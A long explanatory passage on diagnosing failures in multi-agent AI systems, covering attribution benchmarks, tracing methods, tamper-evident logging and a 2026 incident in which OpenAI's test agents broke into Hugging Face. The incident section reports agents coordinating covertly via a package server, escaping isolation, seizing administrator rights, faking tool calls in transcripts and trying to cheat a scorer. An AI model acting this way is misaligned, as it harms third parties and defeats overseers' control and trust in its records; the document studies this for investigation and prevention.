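Size made little difference among the seven small models, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not enough to solve the task. But with the same prompt, the commercial models found the faulty step in 25 to 39 percent of long traces, compared with 0 to 11 percent for the small models. An operator who can use a leading commercial model therefore has less to gain from grafting, which requires access to a model's internals. Operators who do use grafting can still run their agents on a closed model, because the open model only has to read the agents' trace.

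### Records that include what each agent received

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. If an analyst agent calculates with a wrong revenue figure, its output may not show whether the researcher agent supplied that figure or the analyst misread it. Chen and colleagues found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures from these records.

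The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed traces that include each agent's inputs, along with metadata such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the design of the team. Captain-Agent produced 85 of the traces, Magentic-One 91 and SWE-Agent 44. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

The best method that didn't rerun anything was a GPT-4o agent that could look up any step before answering:

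| Records available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |
| Everything, and the team can be rerun | 67% | 33% |

Better record-keeping improved accuracy in identifying the faulty step far more than reruns did. Operators can save the inputs for every run, including runs that are unsafe to repeat.

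The method had the task's correct answer in all these tests. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26 percent from the full records and 28 percent with reruns. The labels are also uncertain, because the annotators at first disagreed on some of them.

In Magentic-One, step accuracy rose from 8 percent for faults in the first third of the run to 19 percent in the middle third and 52 percent in the last. Yet this team's failures are concentrated in the early steps, when its coordinator plans the task and assigns the work. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later search fails, and the failed search is much easier to notice.

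Agent accuracy can also overstate how well a method diagnoses faults. Agents that browse the web, process data or edit code caused about half of the failures in TraceElephant. In a team with one browsing agent, an operator who always blamed that agent might be right almost half the time without reading a trace.

### Training a model on failures with known causes

A model can learn the task from labelled failures, but experts need a long time to label each one. AgenTracer produces labels automatically in two ways. It replays failed runs with corrections to find the step that caused the failure, and it plants faults in successful runs. In the earlier revenue example, it could change the researcher's $84 million to $48 million in a successful run and, if the run then failed, label step 3 as the cause. AgenTracer uses these traces to train a language model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement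 learning, with a reward that depends on both the agent and the step the model names.

AgenTracer's published step accuracy on Who&When, when it is not given the correct answers, is 37.3 percent for short traces and 20.7 percent for long ones, or about 32 percent across the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and could not get results consistent with the published ones. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, measured 26.6 percent.

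Jiang and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, ASCon, with fewer than 10 million parameters. It judges each step in light of the steps before and after it and the same agent's other actions. They trained it on 3,208 traces from TracerTraj, the collection built for AgenTracer, and tested it on 790 others. ASCon found the faulty step in 63.3 percent of those 790 traces, but in only 20.1 percent of the Who&When traces.

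DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model with no special training for the task, scored 32.7 percent on TracerTraj and 22.3 percent on Who&When. Who&When therefore seems harder by about 10 points, but ASCon's score fell by 43 points from TracerTraj to Who&When, so much of what ASCon learned probably applies only to TracerTraj's teams, tasks and ways of creating faults.

Planted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones. An inserted error can differ in style from the surrounding text, and it interrupts a run that was otherwise going well. A natural error may follow an ambiguous instruction and several weak search results, with no abrupt change in the run. In the results for ASCon, this effect can't be separated from the change of teams and tasks. AgentForesight, the auditor that reads runs as they happen, also had its largest lead on the kinds of task where most failures were artificial.

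When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's scores to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, its step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3 to 43.5 percent. Such scores can help even when the top-ranked step is usually wrong, because the larger model has fewer plausible steps to compare.

### Learning from successful runs only

Successful runs are easy to collect and need no step labels. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 of them to build a method called OAT. An open language model first turns each step into a list of numbers. OAT then uses a neural controlled differential equation to learn how this list normally changes from the user's request to the finished task. This type of network treats the run as a continuous path and updates its estimate as new steps arrive.

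For each step $t$ of a failed run, the anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual list $h_t$ and the one OAT reconstructs, $\hat{h}_t$:

$$e_t = \left\|h_t - \hat{h}_t\right\|_2^2.$$

OAT flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold so that about 20 percent of the steps in successful runs kept out of the training would exceed it. With this threshold, a run with 50 normal steps would produce about ten false flags.

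Yeh and colleagues labelled every step that contributed to the failure in 88 runs of a single tool-using agent. With the threshold, OAT found 48 percent of these steps, and 44 percent of the steps it flagged had contributed to the failure. For GPT-5, the figures were 18 and 22 percent. Most of OAT's advantage doesn't depend on modelling the run as a path. On F1, which combines these two percentages, two standard outlier methods that scored each step separately reached 0.41, compared with 0.44 for OAT.

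On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the labelled one in 45 percent of runs. This figure is not comparable to step accuracy, which allows only one guess. One random guess was right in 13.7 percent of runs, so three different random guesses should include the labelled step in about 41 percent. OAT's AUROC of 0.76 is better evidence that its ranking is informative. The labelled step usually scored higher than most of the others, though it was often outside the top three.

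OAT took about 16 milliseconds per Who&When trace, or about a second if the operator first has to compute the lists of numbers. GPT-5 took 38 seconds. OAT is therefore fast enough to scan every failed run and pass a few steps to a slower method. Like other detectors that learn from normal runs, it can miss a mistake that also appears in many successful runs.

### Following an error through a graph

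The step with the strangest output may only be repeating someone else's mistake. Graph methods try to find the source by recording which steps used which earlier results. CHIEF, the method Wang and colleagues developed in February 2026, uses a language model for each stage:

1. Divide the run into subtasks and list what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. Draw arrows from each result to the later steps that used it.
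2. Write down what each subtask should achieve, what it needs at the start, which evidence matters and what counts as an acceptable result.
3. Work backwards from the last subtask, looking for results that don't meet these criteria. Within each suspicious subtask, check the agents and then their individual steps.
4. For each suspicious step, check whether its inputs were already wrong. If they were, follow the arrows back to the step where correct information first became incorrect.

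In the revenue example, the published figure fails the criterion because it doesn't match the annual report. The arrows lead back through the analyst's calculation to step 3, where the researcher had the right report but produced the wrong number. The method can establish this only if the trace contains the relevant part of the report. The search can end at the wrong step if the model draws a wrong arrow or writes a poor criterion.

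Without the correct answers, CHIEF found the faulty step in 45.6 percent of short traces and 29.3 percent of long ones. Supplying the answers raised accuracy on short traces to 52.0 percent but made no difference on long ones. Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, with the answers supplied. A prompt with the graph alone found the step in 24.6 percent of short traces, so more than half of CHIEF's accuracy on them came from the criteria and the tests for inherited errors. CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens on a long trace, compared with 22,000 for the all-at-once prompt.

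EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces that step's information back through earlier steps. It then goes forward through the same steps and marks where an error appears, is passed on, changes or is corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying without progress, because a loop may have no wrong figure to trace. Without this search, EMFA's step accuracy on short traces fell from 50 to 33 percent.

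Without access to the correct answers, EMFA found the faulty step in 32.8 percent of the 58 long traces and CHIEF found it in 29.3 percent, a difference of two traces. EMFA's results also depend on the model. It scored 50 percent on short traces with GPT-4o, but about 40 percent with three newer open models.

Simple rules can do some of this checking without a language model. EMFA uses fixed checks to catch required actions that an agent left out. In the revenue example, a rule could require the verifier to open the annual report before approving a draft. A program would then flag the verifier for approving the draft at step 5 without opening the report. The check takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time and is easy to explain. But it would also flag the verifier if the figure were correct, and it would miss the researcher's misreading at step 3. Rule checks are therefore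 best at finding breaches of known procedures, and the investigator still has to work out whether a breach caused the failure.

Graph methods usually use a language model to predict how the run would have ended after a correction. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes corrected versions of the early steps, joins them to the original later steps and predicts the outcome. The combined trace may contradict itself. For example, if the researcher's corrected step reports $84 million, the analyst's original step still uses $48 million, and the model has to infer what the analyst would have done with the corrected figure.

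### Checking a suspect by rerunning the team

Counterfactual replay replaces that guess with an experiment. The investigator restarts the team at the suspected step and corrects that step. Yeh and colleagues describe such methods as intervening at certain steps of a failed run and checking whether the task then succeeds. DoVer, published in 2026, is one example.

Chen and colleagues tested a more limited replay on TraceElephant. Their method proposes up to three suspected steps and describes what each should have produced. It replays the run to the suspected step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the error, and checks the next three steps. In the revenue example, it might tell the researcher to copy the total directly from the 2025 report. If the researcher then states $84 million and the analyst uses it, the test supports step 3 as the source of the error.

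This raised the number of correctly identified steps from about 67 to 73 of the 220. A successful test covers only those three steps, and the wording of the correction also matters. An investigator who gave the writer the right revenue at step 7 could also correct the report, even though the writer didn't introduce the mistake.

Language-model agents may also succeed on a second attempt by chance. Suppose a failed run has a 20 percent chance of success when restarted without any correction, and the investigator tests three irrelevant steps once each. The chance that at least one of these tests succeeds is

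$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49.$$

Repeating each test reduces the problem. If the investigator runs each test five times and requires at least three successes, an irrelevant step passes about 6 percent of the time, and there is a 16 percent chance that at least one of the three irrelevant steps passes. But if correcting the real cause gives only a 60 percent chance of success, the real cause passes the five-run test just 68 percent of the time. The investigator also needs several uncorrected reruns from the same point to tell whether the chance of success without a correction is 20 percent or 60 percent.

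Another method, FAMAS, uses this variation by repeating the failed task many times and statistically analysing how the runs differ. It treats an action that appears mostly in failed runs as a possible cause, although the action might be only a symptom. When given the correct answers, FAMAS found the faulty step in 41.4 percent of the long Who&When traces but only 23.8 percent of the short ones. It used about 432,000 tokens per long trace, 20 times as many as the all-at-once prompt.

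Replay requires an environment that the investigator can restore. Websites change, and a team that has sent an email or made a payment can't safely repeat the action. In such cases, the investigator needs a simulated copy of the team's tools, and the result depends on how closely the copy matches the real tools.

### Which scores are comparable

Several of these methods have scores on Who&When:

| Method | Correct answer supplied? | Step accuracy, short traces | Step accuracy, long traces |
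|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Original step-by-step prompt | No | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| AgenTracer, published score | No | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| FAMAS | Yes | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, step-by-step prompt | Not stated | 52.4% | 35.7% |
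| Claude Opus 4.8, step-by-step prompt | Not stated | 46.0% | 39.3% |

AgenTracer, CHIEF and EMFA are the easiest to compare because they were all tested on the same 184 traces without being given the correct answers. But they use different language models, and some of the comparison figures come from earlier papers rather than new runs. The two newest models were tested on only about half of the traces.

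A simple prompt to a 2026 model thus does about as well as an elaborate method built on an older one. The graphs might improve the newer models too, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tested their methods with any of the five commercial models in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. A fair test would give the same recent model the same traces, with and without the graph.

Even the full benchmark is too small to reliably distinguish methods with similar accuracy. Researchers would need about 390 traces to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a method with 50 percent accuracy and one with 40 percent. This assumes that the two methods' mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to fail on the same traces, fewer traces would be enough.

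Scores from other benchmarks don't belong in the table because the labels mean different things. The labels in Who&When and TraceElephant would mark different steps in the revenue example, and Yeh and colleagues label every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

Nobody has confirmed the Who&When labels by correcting each labelled step and rerunning the team. The experts judged from the traces what would have happened, and some of their choices depend on conventions about responsibility. EMFA contains rules for such cases, including whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. Rules that match the experts' conventions can raise a method's score without making it better at predicting which correction would make the run succeed. Ma and colleagues' escape rooms avoid this problem because a program can label every step, but few deployed teams have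 tasks with such clear answers.

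## Records and investigations: the incidents of 2026

Benchmark studies start from a finished trace, but after a real failure, an investigator has only what the operator decided to record beforehand and whatever the agents left behind. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three groups investigated, each with different records, and those differences explain much of what each group could and couldn't establish.

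### What a record has to contain

The record needs each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Without the inputs, the method tested on TraceElephant found the faulty step much less often.

The record also has to identify the agent behind each action. A role such as "researcher" isn't enough, because an operator may run fifty researchers at once and change their model midweek. Each copy needs its own identifier, linked to the model version, instructions and tools it had at the time. It also needs its own login for every other system it uses, because a database logs agents that share a login as one user.

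The operator should keep the exact request and full result of each tool call. The operator also needs the memory entries that the agent retrieved at each step and a history of changes to the memory store. Otherwise, a later update can erase the entry that misled the agent, even if copies remain in other agents' stores.

Agents may also be able to change the record. One common protection links every entry to the one before it:

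$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, r_k),$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th entry, $\|$ joins two pieces of text, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing entry 5 changes $h_5$ and every fingerprint after it. An agent that controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a machine that the agents can't reach.

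The chain does not protect against an entry that was false from the start. To detect one, the operator needs a second record from the tool's side. If an agent's log contains a query that is missing from the database's log, one of the two logs is wrong.

### Putting messages in order

Clocks on different machines disagree, which matters when an investigator wants to know who made a mistake first. In the earlier revenue example, suppose the researcher's clock runs 5 seconds fast and the other agents' clocks are right:

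| Message | True time | Time in the log | Lamport number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher sends the wrong revenue to the analyst | 10:00:00 | 10:00:05 | 1 |
| Analyst sends the growth figure to the verifier | 10:00:02 | 10:00:02 | 3 |
| Verifier sends the approved draft to the editor | 10:00:04 | 10:00:04 | 5 |

When the messages are sorted by log timestamp, the analyst's comes first and the researcher's last, so an investigator would probably conclude that the error began with the analyst.

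In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that needs no clocks. Event $a$ "happened before" event $b$ if one of these holds:

1. The same agent did both, and $a$ came first.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$.

The researcher sent the revenue figure before the analyst received it, and the analyst received it before sending the growth figure. The researcher's message therefore came first, whatever the clocks showed. To establish this, the investigator needs each message's identifier in both the sender's and the receiver's logs.

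Lamport also showed how agents can number events as they happen. Each agent keeps a counter, adds 1 at every event and attaches the result to its messages. An agent that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the attached one. In the example, the analyst's counter is set to 2 when it receives the revenue, and the verifier's is set to 4 when it receives the growth figure, as the table shows.

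An effect always has a higher number than its cause, but an event with a higher number wasn't necessarily caused by one with a lower number. A fourth agent that has received no messages could start work an hour later and still number its first event 1. If no chain connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages. Vector clocks, a later refinement, detect concurrent events by attaching one counter per agent to every message, so each message in a team of 1,200 agents would carry 1,200 numbers.

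These methods work only for influences that someone recorded. An operator can log reads and writes to a shared file as if they were messages. But delivery robot B reacts to robot A's position, not to a message from A, so the investigator has to use timestamps to work out which robot changed first. A changed 2 seconds before B, so a clock error of 3 seconds could reverse their order in the records.

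### Storage and privacy

A language model usually receives the whole conversation so far at every step, so full copies of the inputs grow with the square of the run's length. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the copies come to

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 2.55 \text{ million tokens},$$

or about 10 megabytes at four bytes per token. The operator can instead store each piece of text once and note which pieces went into each call. That takes about 0.4 megabytes. For a team that completes 1,000 runs a day, six months of records would take about 1.9 terabytes the first way and 73 gigabytes the second. Either is affordable for most companies, though images and video would take far more space.

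Privacy is a harder problem because full inputs contain customers' emails, medical details and sometimes passwords, which makes the log worth stealing. A customer's right to have data deleted also conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. One solution is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key, chain the encrypted entries together, and destroy that customer's key when they ask for deletion. An investigator could still see that a message existed and where it came in the order, but could no longer read it.

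### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program, and switched off safeguards that normally block such work. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all install software from the same internal package server.

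The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from three outside researchers, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the package server as an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

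The incident has several possible starting dates. The first six below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and the last comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which skybrian excerpted:

| 2026, in UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to the package server, the earliest known case |
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
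| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again, after OpenAI has rebuilt the server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |

Hugging Face needs the date of 11 July to determine which of its credentials and servers are suspect. Anyone asking why the agents behaved this way has to go back at least to May, when the agents were still in training.

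### Who noticed, and how

OpenAI had several early warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken it over.

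OpenAI replaced the server, closed the route the agents had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 that day, and agents had a new board working 19 hours later. The repair had removed the old messages, but some of the new agents ran on a model trained while the earlier board was in use.

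Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. The disclosure, dated 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the last recovered action came about 58 hours after the first leak of internal data. Most of those hours fell on a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

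When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alarm that eventually led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. OpenAI writes that this activity was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, and some of the agents involved ran on a different internal model.

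On 20 July, while investigating that alarm, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on the responders' list. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access.

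OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how much attention staff would have given the alert.

### Three sets of records

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning. Its main evidence was a log it recovered while stopping the attack. The agents had left this log on an outside machine they were using as a base. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the log and matched them with records from its own servers. The successful route was hard to find because most of the actions had failed.

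Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial language models, but their safeguards rejected the attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents. They worked through shared accounts and a shared base, which may have made them hard to tell apart from outside.

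OpenAI had the transcripts of the runs, including the agents' reasoning, and could search millions of older runs from training and evaluation. Wijk and colleagues received part of this material: about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine researchers, but could not query the model responsible for most of the attack.

Their records had several gaps:

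- **Time:** The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.
- **Identity:** Agents chose their own names on the board. The researchers first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent.
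- **Missing activity:** When a container (the isolated environment in which an agent works) was reset, recent parts of the transcript disappeared. Most transcripts lacked a little activity, and the researchers estimate that they had just over 90 percent of what agents did on the board.
- **Alteration:** At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the command in the transcript was not the one that ran.

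The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the researchers' finding that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI and the researchers might be referring to different logs, but neither account makes this clear. The transcripts are probably reliable on the general course of the attack, because so many of them agree, but a single result in one transcript is weaker evidence.

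The message board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had already gained administrator rights on the machines that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and they think major changes are unlikely. They could have checked if a copy of the fingerprints had been kept on a separate machine.

Reading the records cost far more than storing them would have. The researchers used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

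### Separating the participants from the rest

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were not involved in the attack. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can show how attackers behaved but not what share of agents attacked, because it would rarely include agents that saw the messages and didn't take part.

For the final set, OpenAI searched for the location of the main message board followed by "zz", the letters that began the agents' messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers' analysis agents then examined what each agent had done. Using the board and joining the attack were separate findings, so their counts differ.

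To check for missing participants, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. If they had traced 98 of the 100, the true share could plausibly be from 93 to nearly 100 percent. The check also covers only the main board. Agents passed some information through other parts of the server and outside services, and an agent that used only those could be missing from their set.

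The count of 700 includes agents that took part only briefly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. An operator could therefore have used presence on the board as a fairly good guide to which agents to distrust, at least by the afternoon of 11 July.

### What the investigators concluded about the cause

Naming the first agent does little to explain this incident. The agent PHASEONE10841 set up the main board, but a different board was already in use five hours earlier, and others had existed since May. Another agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and a third was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Agents also repeated each other's discoveries, sometimes independently. Removing any one agent would probably not have prevented the breach, so the case resembles overdetermined failures, in which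 the but-for test identifies no single agent as a cause.

OpenAI, like Wijk and colleagues, points to tasks that could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Part of the difference may arise because agents that can't finish a task keep working and have longer to find the board. OpenAI found that participation also rose with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed.

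The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's inference that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to the agents' reasoning, many already had a way to produce the required answer but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI had not switched on this check, so these agents could have submitted the answer and passed.

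Hugging Face could not have discovered this mistaken assumption from its logs, which recorded only actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was benchmark solutions, which is consistent with agents simply stealing answers. The reasoning in the transcripts supports the other explanation, although a model's stated reasons may not fully reflect what drives its behaviour.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In several cases, agents that broke out of a task's intended limits received a reward for the result. OpenAI's review of one training run found that agents probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

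This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a trend over time. A stronger test would repeat the training without those rewards and see whether the behaviour still appeared. After the incident, OpenAI tested agents with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary tests. The missing safeguards therefore seem to have mattered a great deal, whatever caused the behaviour.

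### What remains unknown

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the researchers ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, but don't know what. It is unclear how far the attack would have gone if the runs had continued, or whether the agents would have found a way to deceive the scorer they expected.

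The researchers also can't rule out that they missed a well-hidden fake in a transcript, though they found no sign of one.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of the causes in training. The remit of the outside review by Wijk and colleagues excluded training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response, and the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review's dates as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

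METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions too, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Start, discovery and disclosure

OpenAI's agents were involved in at least five related episodes in 2026, and several agents took part in each. The dates on which they began, on which someone noticed and on which the public learned of them are often far apart:

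| Episode | Start | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchange messages | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August |
| Agents in training use other people's Hugging Face accounts | 13 May | Not stated | By 26 August |
| Agents take over the package server | 26 June | Related alert on 27 June, takeover found on 5 July | By 5 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
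| Agents take over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July | By 5 August |

OpenAI gave its talk at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. Using that as the discovery date for the first episode would put the detection delay at 85 days instead of about 14. But the shorter figure could understate the delay, because OpenAI noticed the messages within two weeks but took much longer to recognise how serious they were.

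OpenAI is not the only company affected. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

### Legal duties to log and report

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the article doesn't list what they must contain. A log without agents' inputs or the order of their messages might therefore comply but be of little use for diagnosis. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months.

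Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

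Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Two American states have reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models, but neither has a logging rule like Article 12:

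| Law | Deadline | How certain the developer must be |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days at most, or 10 or 2 in graver cases | A causal link is reasonably likely |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A critical safety incident has occurred |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | It is reasonable to believe that an incident has occurred |

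None of these laws requires a finished diagnosis. By Article 73's standard, for example, the matching credentials of 20 July would probably have been enough to link OpenAI's agents to the intrusion, five weeks before OpenAI published its analysis of the causes. (Article 73 itself would not have applied, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a system reaches the market.)

Under SB 53, however, a developer may need to know something about an incident's cause before it can tell whether it must report the incident. Three of the law's four categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the Hugging Face intrusion did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents faked parts of their transcripts, but apparently to mislead an automatic scorer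 rather than the people at OpenAI. Whether that counts as deceiving the developer is a legal question, and almost all the evidence about the agents' aims comes from their recorded reasoning.

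## Deciding what to stop, and when

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access a week before it learned whose agents they were. Operators often have to choose an intervention (an action on the running system) before they are sure of the cause. The choice then depends on both which cause is most likely and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### What each intervention assumes

| Intervention | What it assumes | How it can fail |
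|---|---|---|
| Warn the agents | They can find and correct the error themselves | The warning distracts an agent that was right |
| Slow the team down | Harm grows with the number or speed of actions | One slow action does irreversible damage |
| Isolate an agent | The fault comes from that agent | The source is elsewhere, or the team needs the agent |
| Cut a link | The fault travels along that link | The fault takes another path |
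| Restore a saved state | The saved state is older than the fault | The saved state already contains the fault |
| Hand over to a simple fallback | The fallback works without the faulty part | The fallback uses the same bad data |
| Stop everything | A stopped team does less harm than a running one | Stopping is itself dangerous |

In the delivery robot example, blocking A's radio messages would not help B, because B reacts to A's position. Restoring A's software would not repair A's sensor. On Interstate 24, a simple rule that lowered the speed limit whenever traffic slowed would be a poor fallback for the gantry with the broken sensor, because it would rely on the same false reading of 25 miles per hour.

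Sometimes the best place to intervene is in the software around the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* suggests where to intervene for each of its 20 failure modes. For example, an agent may conclude that it lacks an ability because one route to a tool refused its request. The paper suggests repairing the software that connects the agent to its tools, which restarting the agent would leave unchanged. These suggestions are not based on a trial.

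### Where a team can safely stop

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without serious harm while people work out what to do. A delivery robot can usually reach one by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its fallback has to keep it flying until it lands. Switching off a power grid would cut the supply to hospitals and traffic signals, so grid operators try to disconnect the faulty section and keep the rest running.

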